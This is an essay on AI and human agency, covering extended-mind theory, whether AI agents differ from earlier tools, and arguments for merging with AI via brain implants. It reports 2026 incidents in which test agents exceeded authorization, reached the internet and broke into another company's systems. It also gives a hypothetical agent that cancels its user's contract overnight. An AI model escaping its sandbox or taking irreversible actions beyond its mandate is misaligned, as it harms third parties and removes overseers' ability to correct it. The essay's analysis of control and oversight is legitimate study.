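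A chatbot is readily available, since typing a question takes seconds. But it is less dependable than a page of handwriting, because the user may get a different answer to the same question on a different day. Clark and Chalmers said that they would hesitate to credit a person with a belief if she had to struggle to retrieve it and didn't always succeed.

Clark thought that mobile access to Google failed the condition of automatic trust, because people examine search results more critically than they examine their memories. Whether a chatbot meets the condition depends on the user. By this test, it can become part of the mind of someone who believes its answers without checking them, but not of someone who checks what she reads. Meeting the condition is therefore no achievement, and Sterelny's worry applies fully, because the user has little means of knowing who shaped an answer or why. Gutoreva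 and colleagues, though enthusiastic, warn that fluent language can give a system more authority than it deserves.

Only some of what a chatbot provides meets the condition of past endorsement. If a user tells it her sister's address and it stores the address for later, the entry is as much hers as anything in Otto's notebook is his. An answer that the program composes on the spot does not meet the condition, because she has never seen it before and so cannot have endorsed it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for this kind of joint production, which they place between what a person intends from within and what an extended process brings in from outside. Gutoreva and colleagues make the related point that earlier tools supported particular mental functions, while generative AI itself explains,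 weighs evidence and recommends.

Dropping this condition, as Clark's shorter list does, would save the claim about the chatbot, but it would also imply that a trusting user who always carried the program already believed whatever it was going to tell her, even on subjects she had never thought about and even when its answers contradicted each other. Nobody believes that much, so the condition that Clark and Chalmers were least sure of matters most for a device that produces new claims.

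Otto also decides when to look in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers did not list this feature, perhaps because anyone who uses a notebook must do the same. Smart and colleagues noticed its importance when they built "Digital Andy", a language model connected to a database of Clark's writings, and asked whether the database was part of the model's extended mind. When someone asks Digital Andy a question, a separate app searches the database and passes the relevant text to the model, which does not start the search itself. Chiefly for this reason, they concluded that it was not, though not all three of them agree on how much this matters. The same test applies to people. A woman who asks a chatbot a question starts the search herself, as Otto does. If an assistant monitors her work and offers a suggestion before she asks for anything, she is in the model's position, receiving material from a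 search she did not start.

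## The view that advanced AI breaks with the history of tools

An assistant that searches before its user asks is still a modest departure from Otto's notebook. Some AI agents now take an instruction, decide what they need to find out, act on what they learn and carry on for hours while the user does something else. People who expect such systems to be good for human agency often reason from the record of earlier technology:

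1. Past tools enlarged human agency.
2. AI is a tool.
3. So AI will enlarge human agency too.

Both premises are plausible. A lever lets a person move a stone she couldn't lift, and writing lets her make a promise to someone on another continent. AI systems are also things people make and use for their own purposes. But this is an argument from experience, so the conclusion could be false even if both premises were true. Its strength depends on how closely AI resembles the tools in the first premise. A critic can even accept Clark's thesis that people have always made outside resources part of their thinking, because a notebook and an AI agent could both belong to someone's mind and still differ in how they affect her control over her life.

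The first premise has exceptions. The complexity scientist David Krakauer has stressed that some tools, unlike others, leave people less skilled once they put them away. But critics can accept the premise as a rough generalization and still ask whether AI is a tool in the same sense as the others.

### What earlier tools left to people

A hammer has no aims and does nothing until someone picks it up. That person has already decided what to build, and judges after each blow whether the nail is going in straight. When people say that a tool enlarges agency, they usually mean that it adds strength, speed or memory to a plan somebody already has.

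An AI agent can make decisions that earlier tools left to their users. Suppose the owner of a small shop wants to spend less on deliveries. With a spreadsheet, she enters her costs, looks at the totals and decides what to do. With an agent, she can tell it to cut the costs by a tenth and go to bed. Overnight, it compares carriers, writes to three of them and cancels her contract with the present one. She chose the aim of saving money, but the agent adopted the further aim of dropping the carrier, acted on it while she slept, and accepted a greater risk of late parcels in exchange for a lower price. She might approve in the morning, but the carrier will already have received the cancellation.

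On this view, an AI agent differs from earlier tools because it picks intermediate goals that nobody gave it and keeps adjusting its behaviour until it reaches them. The argument doesn't depend on whether the agent has aims in the sense that a person does.

Some older devices lack one or another of the hammer's features. A mousetrap works while its owner is asleep, and a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without anyone touching it. But their makers decided in advance everything these devices would do. A sheepdog has aims of its own and uses judgement, but it can't write letters, spend money or run software. Advanced AI is new because it combines these differences from the hammer with the ability to do all three.

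*Synthetic Socio-Technical Systems* (2024) describes part of this change as a shift from interacting through technology to interacting with it. People use a telephone to talk to each other, but they talk to a chatbot itself. Judgement also matters more when a program repeats a decision thousands of times. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly points out that when employers rejected qualified women and minority applicants one at a time, a human "still had to be burdened with those individual decisions". A screening program removes that burden, along with the chances for someone to reconsider.

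### How much agents do alone in late 2026

The best-known measure of how long an agent can work unaided is the "50% time horizon", which METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

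The horizon has grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts it at about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for the later figure was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest problems in the test and METR had few harder ones to find its limit. In May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, an estimate that *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) also describes as noisy.

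METR then added much longer tasks and published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

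The same update gives the other side some support. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also included tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI therefore seems weakest at the part of the work that earlier tools left to people. That weakness doesn't stop people from leaving judgement to AI, however. While the shop owner sleeps, her agent has to weigh price against reliability, whether or not it does so well.

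A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that nobody is watching. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues this from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He finds that at an 80% success rate, agents manage tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty equipment. Estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. On real work, then, agents succeed half the time on tasks of a few hours at most, which is still long enough for an agent to do a great deal between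 human instructions.

An agent may also do things that nobody instructed it to do. In *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026), a guest column in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, a former software developer recalls that a program once stayed in the environment its developers had built and could reach another system only if someone gave it access. In several incidents in 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond what the laboratories had authorized. Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) describes the most prominent one, in which models taking a test got onto the open internet and broke into another company's systems.

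### Counting harmless technologies

Putting the reassuring argument into numbers shows how much depends on which technologies one counts. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect after an unbroken run of one outcome. Suppose that every new technology has the same unknown chance p of doing serious harm, and that before looking at any cases one considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n harmless technologies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Weighting each value of p by how well it fits that run gives the chance that the next technology is harmful:

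∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, after 100 harmless technologies, the chance that the next one is harmful is 1 in 102. But if only three of the hundred resemble AI in the ways that matter, the other 97 don't count as evidence, and the chance is 1 in 5.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has a list of a hundred technologies with an agreed verdict on each, and the car is counted as harmless even though it has done harm. The dispute is over which cases to count. Someone who finds the record reassuring includes hammers, looms and telephones because they are all tools. A critic includes only things that people have sent off to pursue a goal with little supervision. The best examples of those may be animals, people and organizations, such as sheepdogs, hired managers and chartered companies.

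Some members of this smaller group have done serious harm. London merchants set up the East India Company to trade in goods such as spices, and it came to rule much of India. If h of the n past cases did serious harm, Laplace's rule becomes (h + 1) / (n + 2). One harmful case out of three therefore raises the chance of serious harm to 2 in 5.

Someone unsure which count is right can weight the two estimates by her confidence in each count. If she is 90% confident that all hundred technologies belong and gives the remaining 10% to the count of three, her overall estimate is 0.9 × 1/102 + 0.1 × 1/5, or about 1 in 35. This is almost three times the estimate from the count of a hundred alone, and most of it comes from the count of three, even though she thinks that count is unlikely to be right.

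With no relevant cases, the rule puts the chance of harm at 1 in 2, but that figure comes entirely from the starting assumption and is not evidence that AI is dangerous. Counting fewer past cases as relevant only takes away a reason for confidence. To show a danger, the critic needs to explain how AI would cause harm.

Laplace made a similar point about his best-known example, the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years long and calculated odds of more than 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, but added that the odds are far better for someone who understands why it rises. In the same way, knowing what makes an agent exceed its instructions, and what would stop it, tells us more about AI than any number of examples of earlier tools.

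### What the record leaves out

Even the long count is probably too favourable, because the people a technology harmed wrote little of its history. English handloom weavers petitioned Parliament as power looms drove down their earnings in the early nineteenth century, but most of them left no account of their lives. Peoples conquered by European armies with firearms left far fewer descriptions of guns than their conquerors did. The first premise may therefore hold mainly for the people whose records survive. Most technologies may still have done more good than harm, and many of the weavers' grandchildren were better off than the weavers. But a total for humanity doesn't show when a tool increases one person's agency by reducing another's.

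A favourable record can also be accurate and still mislead about the future, as it would have for draught horses. They had pulled ploughs for centuries, and nineteenth-century inventions gave them more work, including pulling mechanical reapers and street trams and powering threshing machines. Railways also increased demand for horses, which carried goods to and from the stations. The number of horses and mules in the United States reached about 26 million in the 1910s. By 1960, after farmers and hauliers had switched to tractors and lorries, it had fallen to about 3 million.

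Until now, every tool has needed a person to decide what to do with it. If that is why tools have been good for human agency, centuries of good results are weak evidence about a machine that needs people to decide much less. Experience up to 1890 similarly suggested that machines made horses more useful, but this was true only until engines replaced the horses' muscle. The economist Wassily Leontief applied the comparison to human workers in the 1980s.

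The comparison with horses is limited because people can refuse to use AI, tax it or forbid some of its uses, while horses didn't own the farms or have a say in whether farmers bought tractors. This protects people only as long as they keep those powers, and it protects some better than others. For example, a worker may have little say when her employer hands her tasks to an AI agent.

### The reply that AI is normal technology

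The fullest reply comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and argues that staying in control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is minor. The idea is meant as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species.

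Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case concerns how inventions come to affect society. Researchers develop a method, companies build it into products, and people and organizations must then adopt them. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect transformation to take decades even if the models improve quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. They also report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

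The guide concludes that if benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, then individuals, companies and governments have many chances to shape the outcome. Many of the limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, even if a program becomes better at designing medicines, those medicines still have to wait for clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of this.

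Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the worry that people will be left with nothing to contribute. They argue that human intelligence is special because people master tools, including AI, and that it has no fixed biological ceiling, so better AI can raise human performance too. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections. They also expect people to spend more and more of their working time controlling AI systems. This suggests a reply to the horse comparison, because a horse couldn't learn to drive a tractor. But the reply works only where a person and an AI system together do better than the system alone, and they accept that AI is far ahead of people in chess.

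In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a writer who posts as oliviahelens criticizes how Narayanan and Kapoor use history. The writer says the two move from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with past technologies, and then to calling it normal. The writer accepts that the effects may be gradual at first and that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but says the real question is whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

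The critique is right that a slow start doesn't settle whether a technology is normal or abnormal, since horses lost their place over several decades. But the guide denies that Narayanan and Kapoor are sorting technologies this way. They say we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they support this mainly with their account of the stages through which technology comes to affect society. This is a better kind of argument than counting past cases, because it identifies what is supposed to keep people in control. But it weakens if AI can do harm without passing through those stages.

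The incidents of 2026 challenged this point because the agents got out while their developers were still testing them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), published in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter in September, admits that the original essay paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and testing, and was too confident that companies would take basic precautions. It also admits that the original understated how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how fast they could improve in a field such as cybersecurity.

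The essay maintains that the larger view still holds. It distinguishes alignment, which means making an AI system less inclined to do harm, from control, which means restricting the system from outside. It argues that known control methods, which OpenAI didn't use, would have prevented the most prominent incident. It therefore recommends making companies liable for what their agents do and spending more on control, which it no longer treats as a solved problem. It also says the agents' misbehaviour supports its "continuity hypothesis", because the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

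This is a fair reading of the incidents, but it makes safety depend on control improving as fast as the agents do. The essay is only cautiously optimistic that control can keep up, whereas the original essay made staying in control sound easier. The reassurance also depends on how companies behave, which the essay admits to having misjudged once already.

According to a footnote in the guide, the whole thesis might be wrong, and this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself. There are signs of movement in that direction. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarizes an investigation that METR published in November. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Human researchers were still in control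 and mostly used the models as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that faster research doesn't remove the limits outside the laboratory. They also co-wrote a paper that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). An unreliable agent is poorly suited to running a company, but it can still do damage if someone lets it try to run one.

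### Watson's third option

In *Observing the Environment of Technology*, Steven Watson (2025), who studies AI and education at Cambridge, treats technology as an "autopoietic" system, one that produces and maintains its own structure. He rejects both the view that AI is a tool we command and the view that it is a force we should fear. He takes the concept of autopoiesis from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who applied it to law. A court sorts actions into legal and illegal and ignores anything irrelevant to that distinction, but public outrage can change what the law counts as illegal over time.

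The University of Cambridge's *Don't worry about Generative AI. It's just part of our cyborg-like future* explains how Watson applies this to chatbots. A chatbot sorts its inputs by whether they "work" or "fail". When users try new phrases or ways round its restrictions, developers adjust the program, and people then change how they use it. For example, users wanted chatbots that could produce images, developers supplied them, and worries about faked pictures led to restrictions. These then blocked some honest requests on sensitive subjects, which is likely to lead to further changes. Watson calls this co-evolution and compares the relationship to prosthetics and pacemakers. He expects the boundary between people and machines to blur while the two remain distinct.

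Watson is right that influence runs both ways, and his account fits a chatbot better than the first premise does, which treats a tool as simply adding to its user's powers. But co-evolution needn't be good for both sides. Horses, farmers and farm machinery shaped one another for generations, and then the tractor replaced the horses. In Watson's example, the developers make the adjustments, so a company mediates between the user and the system that is supposed to be evolving with her. Developers may change a chatbot's behaviour for reasons its users never learn, whereas doctors explain a pacemaker's purpose to the patient. Watson advises helping teachers and students think about how they use AI and how it is changing their work. This might help them notice changes in a chatbot's behaviour, but it gives them no power to refuse those changes.

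### What history can show about safety

The history of technology contains good evidence about how people make dangerous machines safer. Steam boilers exploded and killed people throughout the nineteenth century. Engineers investigated the causes, insurers sent inspectors, and governments and engineering societies introduced rules for building and running boilers. These measures, and not just growing familiarity with steam power, made explosions much rarer.

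The process worked under favourable conditions. A boiler explosion was impossible to miss, it harmed only the people nearby, and the survivors could change the next design. Boilers also didn't adapt to the inspectors. In effect, the continuity hypothesis is that AI still meets these conditions well enough for people to learn from its failures. The incidents of 2026 fit that claim, because people found out what the agents had done and had time to respond. But neither those incidents nor the history of boilers can show that a more capable agent would be as easy to catch.

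History therefore supports the modest claim that people can bring a dangerous technology under control when its failures are visible and limited. We can't infer from it whether the failures of AI agents will stay visible and limited. The relevant evidence is the much shorter record of the agents themselves, including how often they exceed their instructions when they can, how often someone notices, and whether that person can still stop them.

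## The view that people should merge with AI to keep control

People who fear that they won't always be able to stop AI agents can try to restrict the agents or make people better at keeping up with them. Advocates of merging favor the second approach because they think people will stay in charge only if they join their minds to the machines.

### The case for merging

In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, makes the case for merging with AI. He predicts that superhuman AI will arrive unless people destroy themselves first. If humans and AI are then two species that both want to dominate the planet, he expects them to come into conflict, so he considers a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, humanity may turn out to be the "biological bootloader" (the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system) "for digital intelligence".

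Altman uses the word "merge" loosely, to cover both electrodes in the brain and a very close friendship with a chatbot. He thinks the merge has already begun, because phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. Both examples weaken the case for merging as a way to keep control, since they describe technology controlling people. TechRadar reported in 2025 that he now expected the merge to happen slowly. According to The Nation (2026), he wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them.

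TRT World quotes Elon Musk as saying that Neuralink's ultimate goal is to "help humanity keep pace with artificial intelligence". In interviews after he founded the company, he argued that people with phones are already part machine and that their weak point is output, because they read quickly from a screen but type slowly with two thumbs.

D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, told the TED conference in Vancouver in 2026 that "the merger of humans and AI" would be "the next major transition". TED's summary of the talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, mentions evolutionary biology and his advice to "eat the AI". Biologists use "major transition" for events such as the origin of complex cells, when one cell took in a bacterium whose descendants became mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. If Phoenix has this comparison in mind, it matters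 a great deal whether people absorb AI or AI absorbs them, because the bacteria that became mitochondria lost nearly all their genes and can no longer live alone.

*Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto published in October, proposes a programme based on these ideas. It describes a "bandwidth problem" in which AI grows more capable while people still steer it with keyboards, screens and clicks. Pugnet contrasts "alignment-by-control", which constrains an AI system from outside, with "alignment-by-integration", which couples human values and intentions to the system directly. He expects control to work for the next few years but thinks only integration will last. He wants BCIs to carry more information between people and AI, to teach AI what people want by using their brain signals, and to let AI developers use the brain itself as a blueprint.

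Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI will soon do far more, and far faster, than unaided people can follow.
2. People can't direct such systems because the link between brain and computer is too slow.
3. Brain implants or similar devices can make the link much faster.
4. With a fast enough link, people will stay in charge.

METR's measurements of how long AI agents can work alone give the first premise some support. Altman's version doesn't need the second, because he hopes to prevent conflict by putting humans and AI on one team. But he has to assume that the team's members would share the same goals, which merging doesn't guarantee, just as people from two merged companies can keep fighting inside the new one.

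### Implants in late 2026

Investors have put a lot of money into the third premise. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion raised or committed across 31 companies by late November, including $1.24 billion for Neuralink, $703 million for Science Corporation, $405 million for Precision Neuroscience, $325 million for Synchron and $252 million for Merge Labs. *'The brain can recover'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Precision's latest round, of $250 million, valued the company at just over $1 billion. *成立半年融资近6亿元，超声脑机接口能否“弯道超车”* (钱, 2026) counts 36 deals in China, worth more than 5 billion yuan, in the first half of 2026.

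The number of users has grown more slowly. *Tech oligarchs on the brain* (2026), an article in a Norwegian medical journal, notes that on the last day of 2025 Musk announced that Neuralink would mass-produce its implant and fully automate the surgery in 2026. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) put the number of participants at 21 in January. Neuralink had more than 30 by late November, an increase of roughly one person a month. Its new pivotal trial, LINK, is for people with ALS. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will measure whether the implant stays safe and reliable and how well participants control digital devices, focusing on independence in daily life.

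Neuralink's best results concern the computer pointer. In a statement of 2 October, which the Indian news site ETV Bharat (2026) reproduces, the company reported a record of 11.32 bits per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Researchers commonly score pointer control by asking the user to select highlighted squares on a grid of N squares:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

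On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection conveys about 9.8 bits, so the record would correspond to one correct selection every 0.87 seconds, without mistakes. Neuralink says that able-bodied people manage 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, though ETV Bharat points out that nobody has independently checked the claim that the record is faster than most of them.

The best result in a 2017 Stanford study was 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The record has therefore roughly tripled in nine years. Musk had predicted that his implants would beat earlier records by orders of magnitude. The increase is impressive for a medical device, but far slower than the recent growth in AI agents' abilities.

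According to the same statement, the time some users spent calibrating the decoder had fallen from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. Neuralink trained a model on recordings from more than 50,000 hours of implant use, and the model handles drifting signals better. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, thinks that a system that works every day without constant correction matters more than showing that brain signals can move a pointer, which is probably true for patients.

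Merge Labs, as its name suggests, is the company closest to the merge argument. Altman co-founded it, and OpenAI invested in it and plans to work with it on scientific models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI quiere probar implantes cerebrales que puedan detectar y tratar el cáncer* (2026). Merge Labs wants to read the brain with ultrasound but hasn't said what it will use the device for, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). By contrast, Gestala's *China's BCI Race Accelerates* (2026) describes a Chinese rival's long-term goal of reading from and writing to the whole brain with ultrasound, though the rival's first product will treat chronic pain.

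The implants in these trials restore abilities their users have lost, which does not amount to merging with AI. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, describes the aim as restoring a channel of communication. No company has shown that its implant helps a healthy person supervise an AI system better than a keyboard would.

### Ten bits a second

The second premise assumes that people have much more to tell a computer than their fingers and voices can deliver. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, challenged this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They estimated that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second, whichever part of the body is used.

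Zheng and Meister illustrate their method with a fast typist. At 120 words a minute and five characters a word, she types ten characters a second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits. But English is predictable. When Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, asked people to guess the next letter of a text, they were right so often that he estimated each character carries only about one bit. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister got figures of the same order for speech, video games and solving a Rubik's Cube blindfolded.

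They contrast this with the senses, which take in about a billion bits per second. The brain discards nearly all of it before making a decision. They conclude that a bundle of electrodes would not help Musk communicate faster, because his brain would still supply only about 10 bits per second, which a telephone can already carry.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who study the control of movement, argue in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate leaves out most of the information the brain uses to control the body. A person crossing a rocky beach keeps adjusting dozens of muscles without deciding to, and describing her behaviour as a short series of choices misses those adjustments.

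Estimates of how much information speech carries also differ. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, estimated about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. Estimates differ partly because the methods account for different amounts of context. Coupé's team calculated how surprising each syllable is to someone who knows only the one before it. A listener who has followed the whole conversation can predict most syllables much more easily, so she learns less from each.

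The objection about movement is sound, but it helps the merge argument less than it might seem. Zheng and Meister accept that the parts of the brain that handle sensation and movement process far more than 10 bits per second. That extra information would be valuable to someone with a robotic arm, but it's much harder to see how a record of how she keeps her balance would help the shop owner control the agent that cancels her delivery contract.

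In *Why AI can’t overcome low-resolution BCI data* (2026), the implant maker Paradromics accepts that human output runs at 10 to 50 bits per second but argues that devices need a high data rate anyway. With too little data, a speech system must guess most of the words, and the user loses control over what she says. A richer signal could also carry pitch, loudness and tone. Paradromics makes high-data-rate implants, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound for people who can't speak. It supports building implants that can keep up with their users, but gives no reason to expect that a faster implant would give people more to say.

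Paradromics also reports more than 200 bits per second in tests on the auditory cortex of sheep. This figure measures how much information its electrodes can pick up from a brain, not how fast anyone could form intentions and send them.

### A speech implant beside a language model

A rough calculation shows the size of the gap that a faster link would have to close. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported a speech interface that reached 62 words a minute. At about six characters a word, counting the space, and one bit a character:

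62 × 6 / 60 ≈ 6.2 bits per second

The man with ALS who used his implant at home averaged 56 words a minute, or 5.6 bits per second. He was slightly slower than the Stanford participant, but he maintained that speed over nearly two years of daily life.

Language models produce text in tokens, which average about four characters in English. At 100 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a commercial system, a model produces about 400 bits per second, again assuming one bit per character. That is about 70 times the home user's rate.

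| Channel | Words a minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing implant, 2026 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Neuralink typing by imagined finger movements, 2026 | 40 | 4 |
| Speech implant in home use | 56 | 5.6 |
| Stanford speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 6.2 |
| Neuralink's target for its speech trial | 140 | 14 |
| Ordinary speech | 150 | 15 |
| Silent reading | 240 | 24 |
| Language model at 100 tokens a second | 4,000 | 400 |

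The BrainGate figure is the top speed reported in Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). At that speed, the user got 1.6% of words wrong. Neuralink's pointer record doesn't belong in the table because the grid test doesn't adjust for predictability.

Even if an implant user could communicate at the speed of ordinary speech, the model would still write about 27 times faster. The table also suggests that the bottleneck is how fast people can read, whereas Musk thinks it is how fast they can send instructions. A person reads at perhaps 240 words a minute, so she could read only about 6% of what one model writes, and a company may run thousands of copies. A faster way to send instructions wouldn't help her read the rest.

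Raw speed can mislead, since a fast system that gets words wrong, or doesn't know the words its user wants, conveys less than it appears to. Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, propose a measure that corrects for this:

information per intended word = C × I

C is the chance that the system's vocabulary includes the word the user wants, and I is the average information the system conveys when it does. In their example, a user might want any of 1,000 equally likely words. A system that has only 50 of them in its vocabulary but never makes a mistake with those conveys 0.28 bits per intended word. One that has all 1,000 and is right half the time conveys 3.98 bits, although its accuracy looks far worse.

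Measured against everyday spoken English, a 50-word system from 2021 conveyed 4.7% of the available information. The Stanford system, with 125,000 words, conveyed 72.0%, and a 2024 test with the man with ALS reached 93.7%. Multiplying these shares by the speeds above gives about 4.5 bits per second for the Stanford system and 5.2 for the man with ALS, which reverses their order and puts him ahead. The correction is rough because the measure ignores each word's context and the 93.7% comes from an earlier version of his home system.

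The measure excludes speed by design, but it still matters for the merge argument. If a speech implant already conveys over 90% of the information in each word, better decoding can add little. Further gains must come from talking faster, which people with healthy voices can already do.

Systems that don't require opening the skull do far worse. Jayalath and colleagues put them between 0.3% and 3.6%, and the people in those studies were mostly listening to stories, which is easier to arrange than a conversation. The team didn't test ultrasound, but the kind that Merge Labs' founders helped develop tracks blood flow in the brain, which lags behind nerve cell activity by a second or more. It is therefore unlikely to provide rapid output, although it might suit other uses.

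### Bostrom's objection about understanding

In *Superintelligence* (2014), published before Musk founded Neuralink, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people are limited by how fast the brain can extract meaning from data and work out what to do with it, not by how fast data can enter the brain. He noted that the eyes already deliver millions of bits per second. He also doubted that a brain could simply send thoughts to a computer or to another brain. Each brain develops its own way of representing what it knows, whereas computers share standard formats, so the thoughts would first need translating.

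The home user's figures fit this objection. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that he produced nearly 2 million words in 3,800 hours of use. That is about 12 million bits in 13.7 million seconds, an average of 0.9 bits per second, which is less than a sixth of the system's capacity. He was doing other things with the device in that time, and people also pause, listen and think. Transmission speed mattered a great deal when he wanted to speak, but most of the time it wasn't what limited him.

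Giving an order also takes little information. Picking one plan out of a million equally likely ones takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, which is under two seconds of ordinary speech. Stopping an agent takes one bit. The slow part is finding out which plan is best, or noticing that the agent needs to be stopped. The shop owner would have been asleep when her agent cancelled the contract whether she had instructed it by voice, keyboard or implant.

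In October 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, Neuralink's engineers built something close to this for a man who had lost his speech. He thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and an agent running on xAI's model Grok carries out the task on his computer by itself. The company presents this as a first illustration of what a faster link would allow. The feature increases the man's agency, because he can set an aim and have the agent pursue it. But someone who can talk gets the same service from a microphone, and once the agent starts, the implant gives the man no better view of what the agent is doing than a microphone would.

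Besides faster instructions, Pugnet wants AI to learn from brain signals what people value. It would then need fewer instructions, which would get round the limit on human output. But this would depend on the AI's ability to learn, and its learning could go wrong. Brain signals might also reveal the wrong thing. A recording made while someone looks at a cake may show that she wants it, but it won't easily show whether she approves of wanting it, and autonomy depends on that approval.

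Advocates can also argue that implants will eventually improve people's understanding by adding memory or reasoning. Pugnet hopes that BCIs will widen the mind as well as its connection to machines. If implants did this, they would directly answer Bostrom's objection. But nobody has built such devices, and results from implants that let people move a pointer or speak give little help in judging the prediction.

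### Which side sets the pace?

Suppose that engineers do build a fast link in both directions. The fourth premise says that people would then be in charge, but coupling alone doesn't settle who leads. Pugnet's own metaphor illustrates the difficulty. In physics, phase locking happens when two rhythms fall into step, and a standard model of two oscillators gives the speed at which they do so:

shared speed = (m × human speed + h × machine speed) / (h + m)

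Here h is how strongly the human adjusts to the machine, and m is how strongly the machine adjusts to the human. If the machine adjusts three times as strongly as the human, the pair settles at a speed three-quarters of the way from the machine's to the human's. If the human adjusts three times as strongly as the machine, the pair settles close to the machine's speed. The human and machine are equally well locked in both cases.

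The formula shows a condition that the merge argument leaves out, although it describes oscillators rather than people and is no evidence about AI. An implant keeps someone in control only if the machine adjusts to her more than she adjusts to it, and whoever designs the link and its software decides that. A company that sells both the implant and the AI would have a lot of influence over the result. Pugnet does say that people must set the terms of integration while they still can. But people who can set those terms may also be able to set the terms for AI systems without getting implants.

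### Would the merged being be the same person?

Susan Schneider, a philosopher of mind, warns in *Artificial You* (2019) and in newspaper articles that a person who tries to merge with AI by replacing or enhancing enough of their brain may end their own existence and leave a different being in their place.

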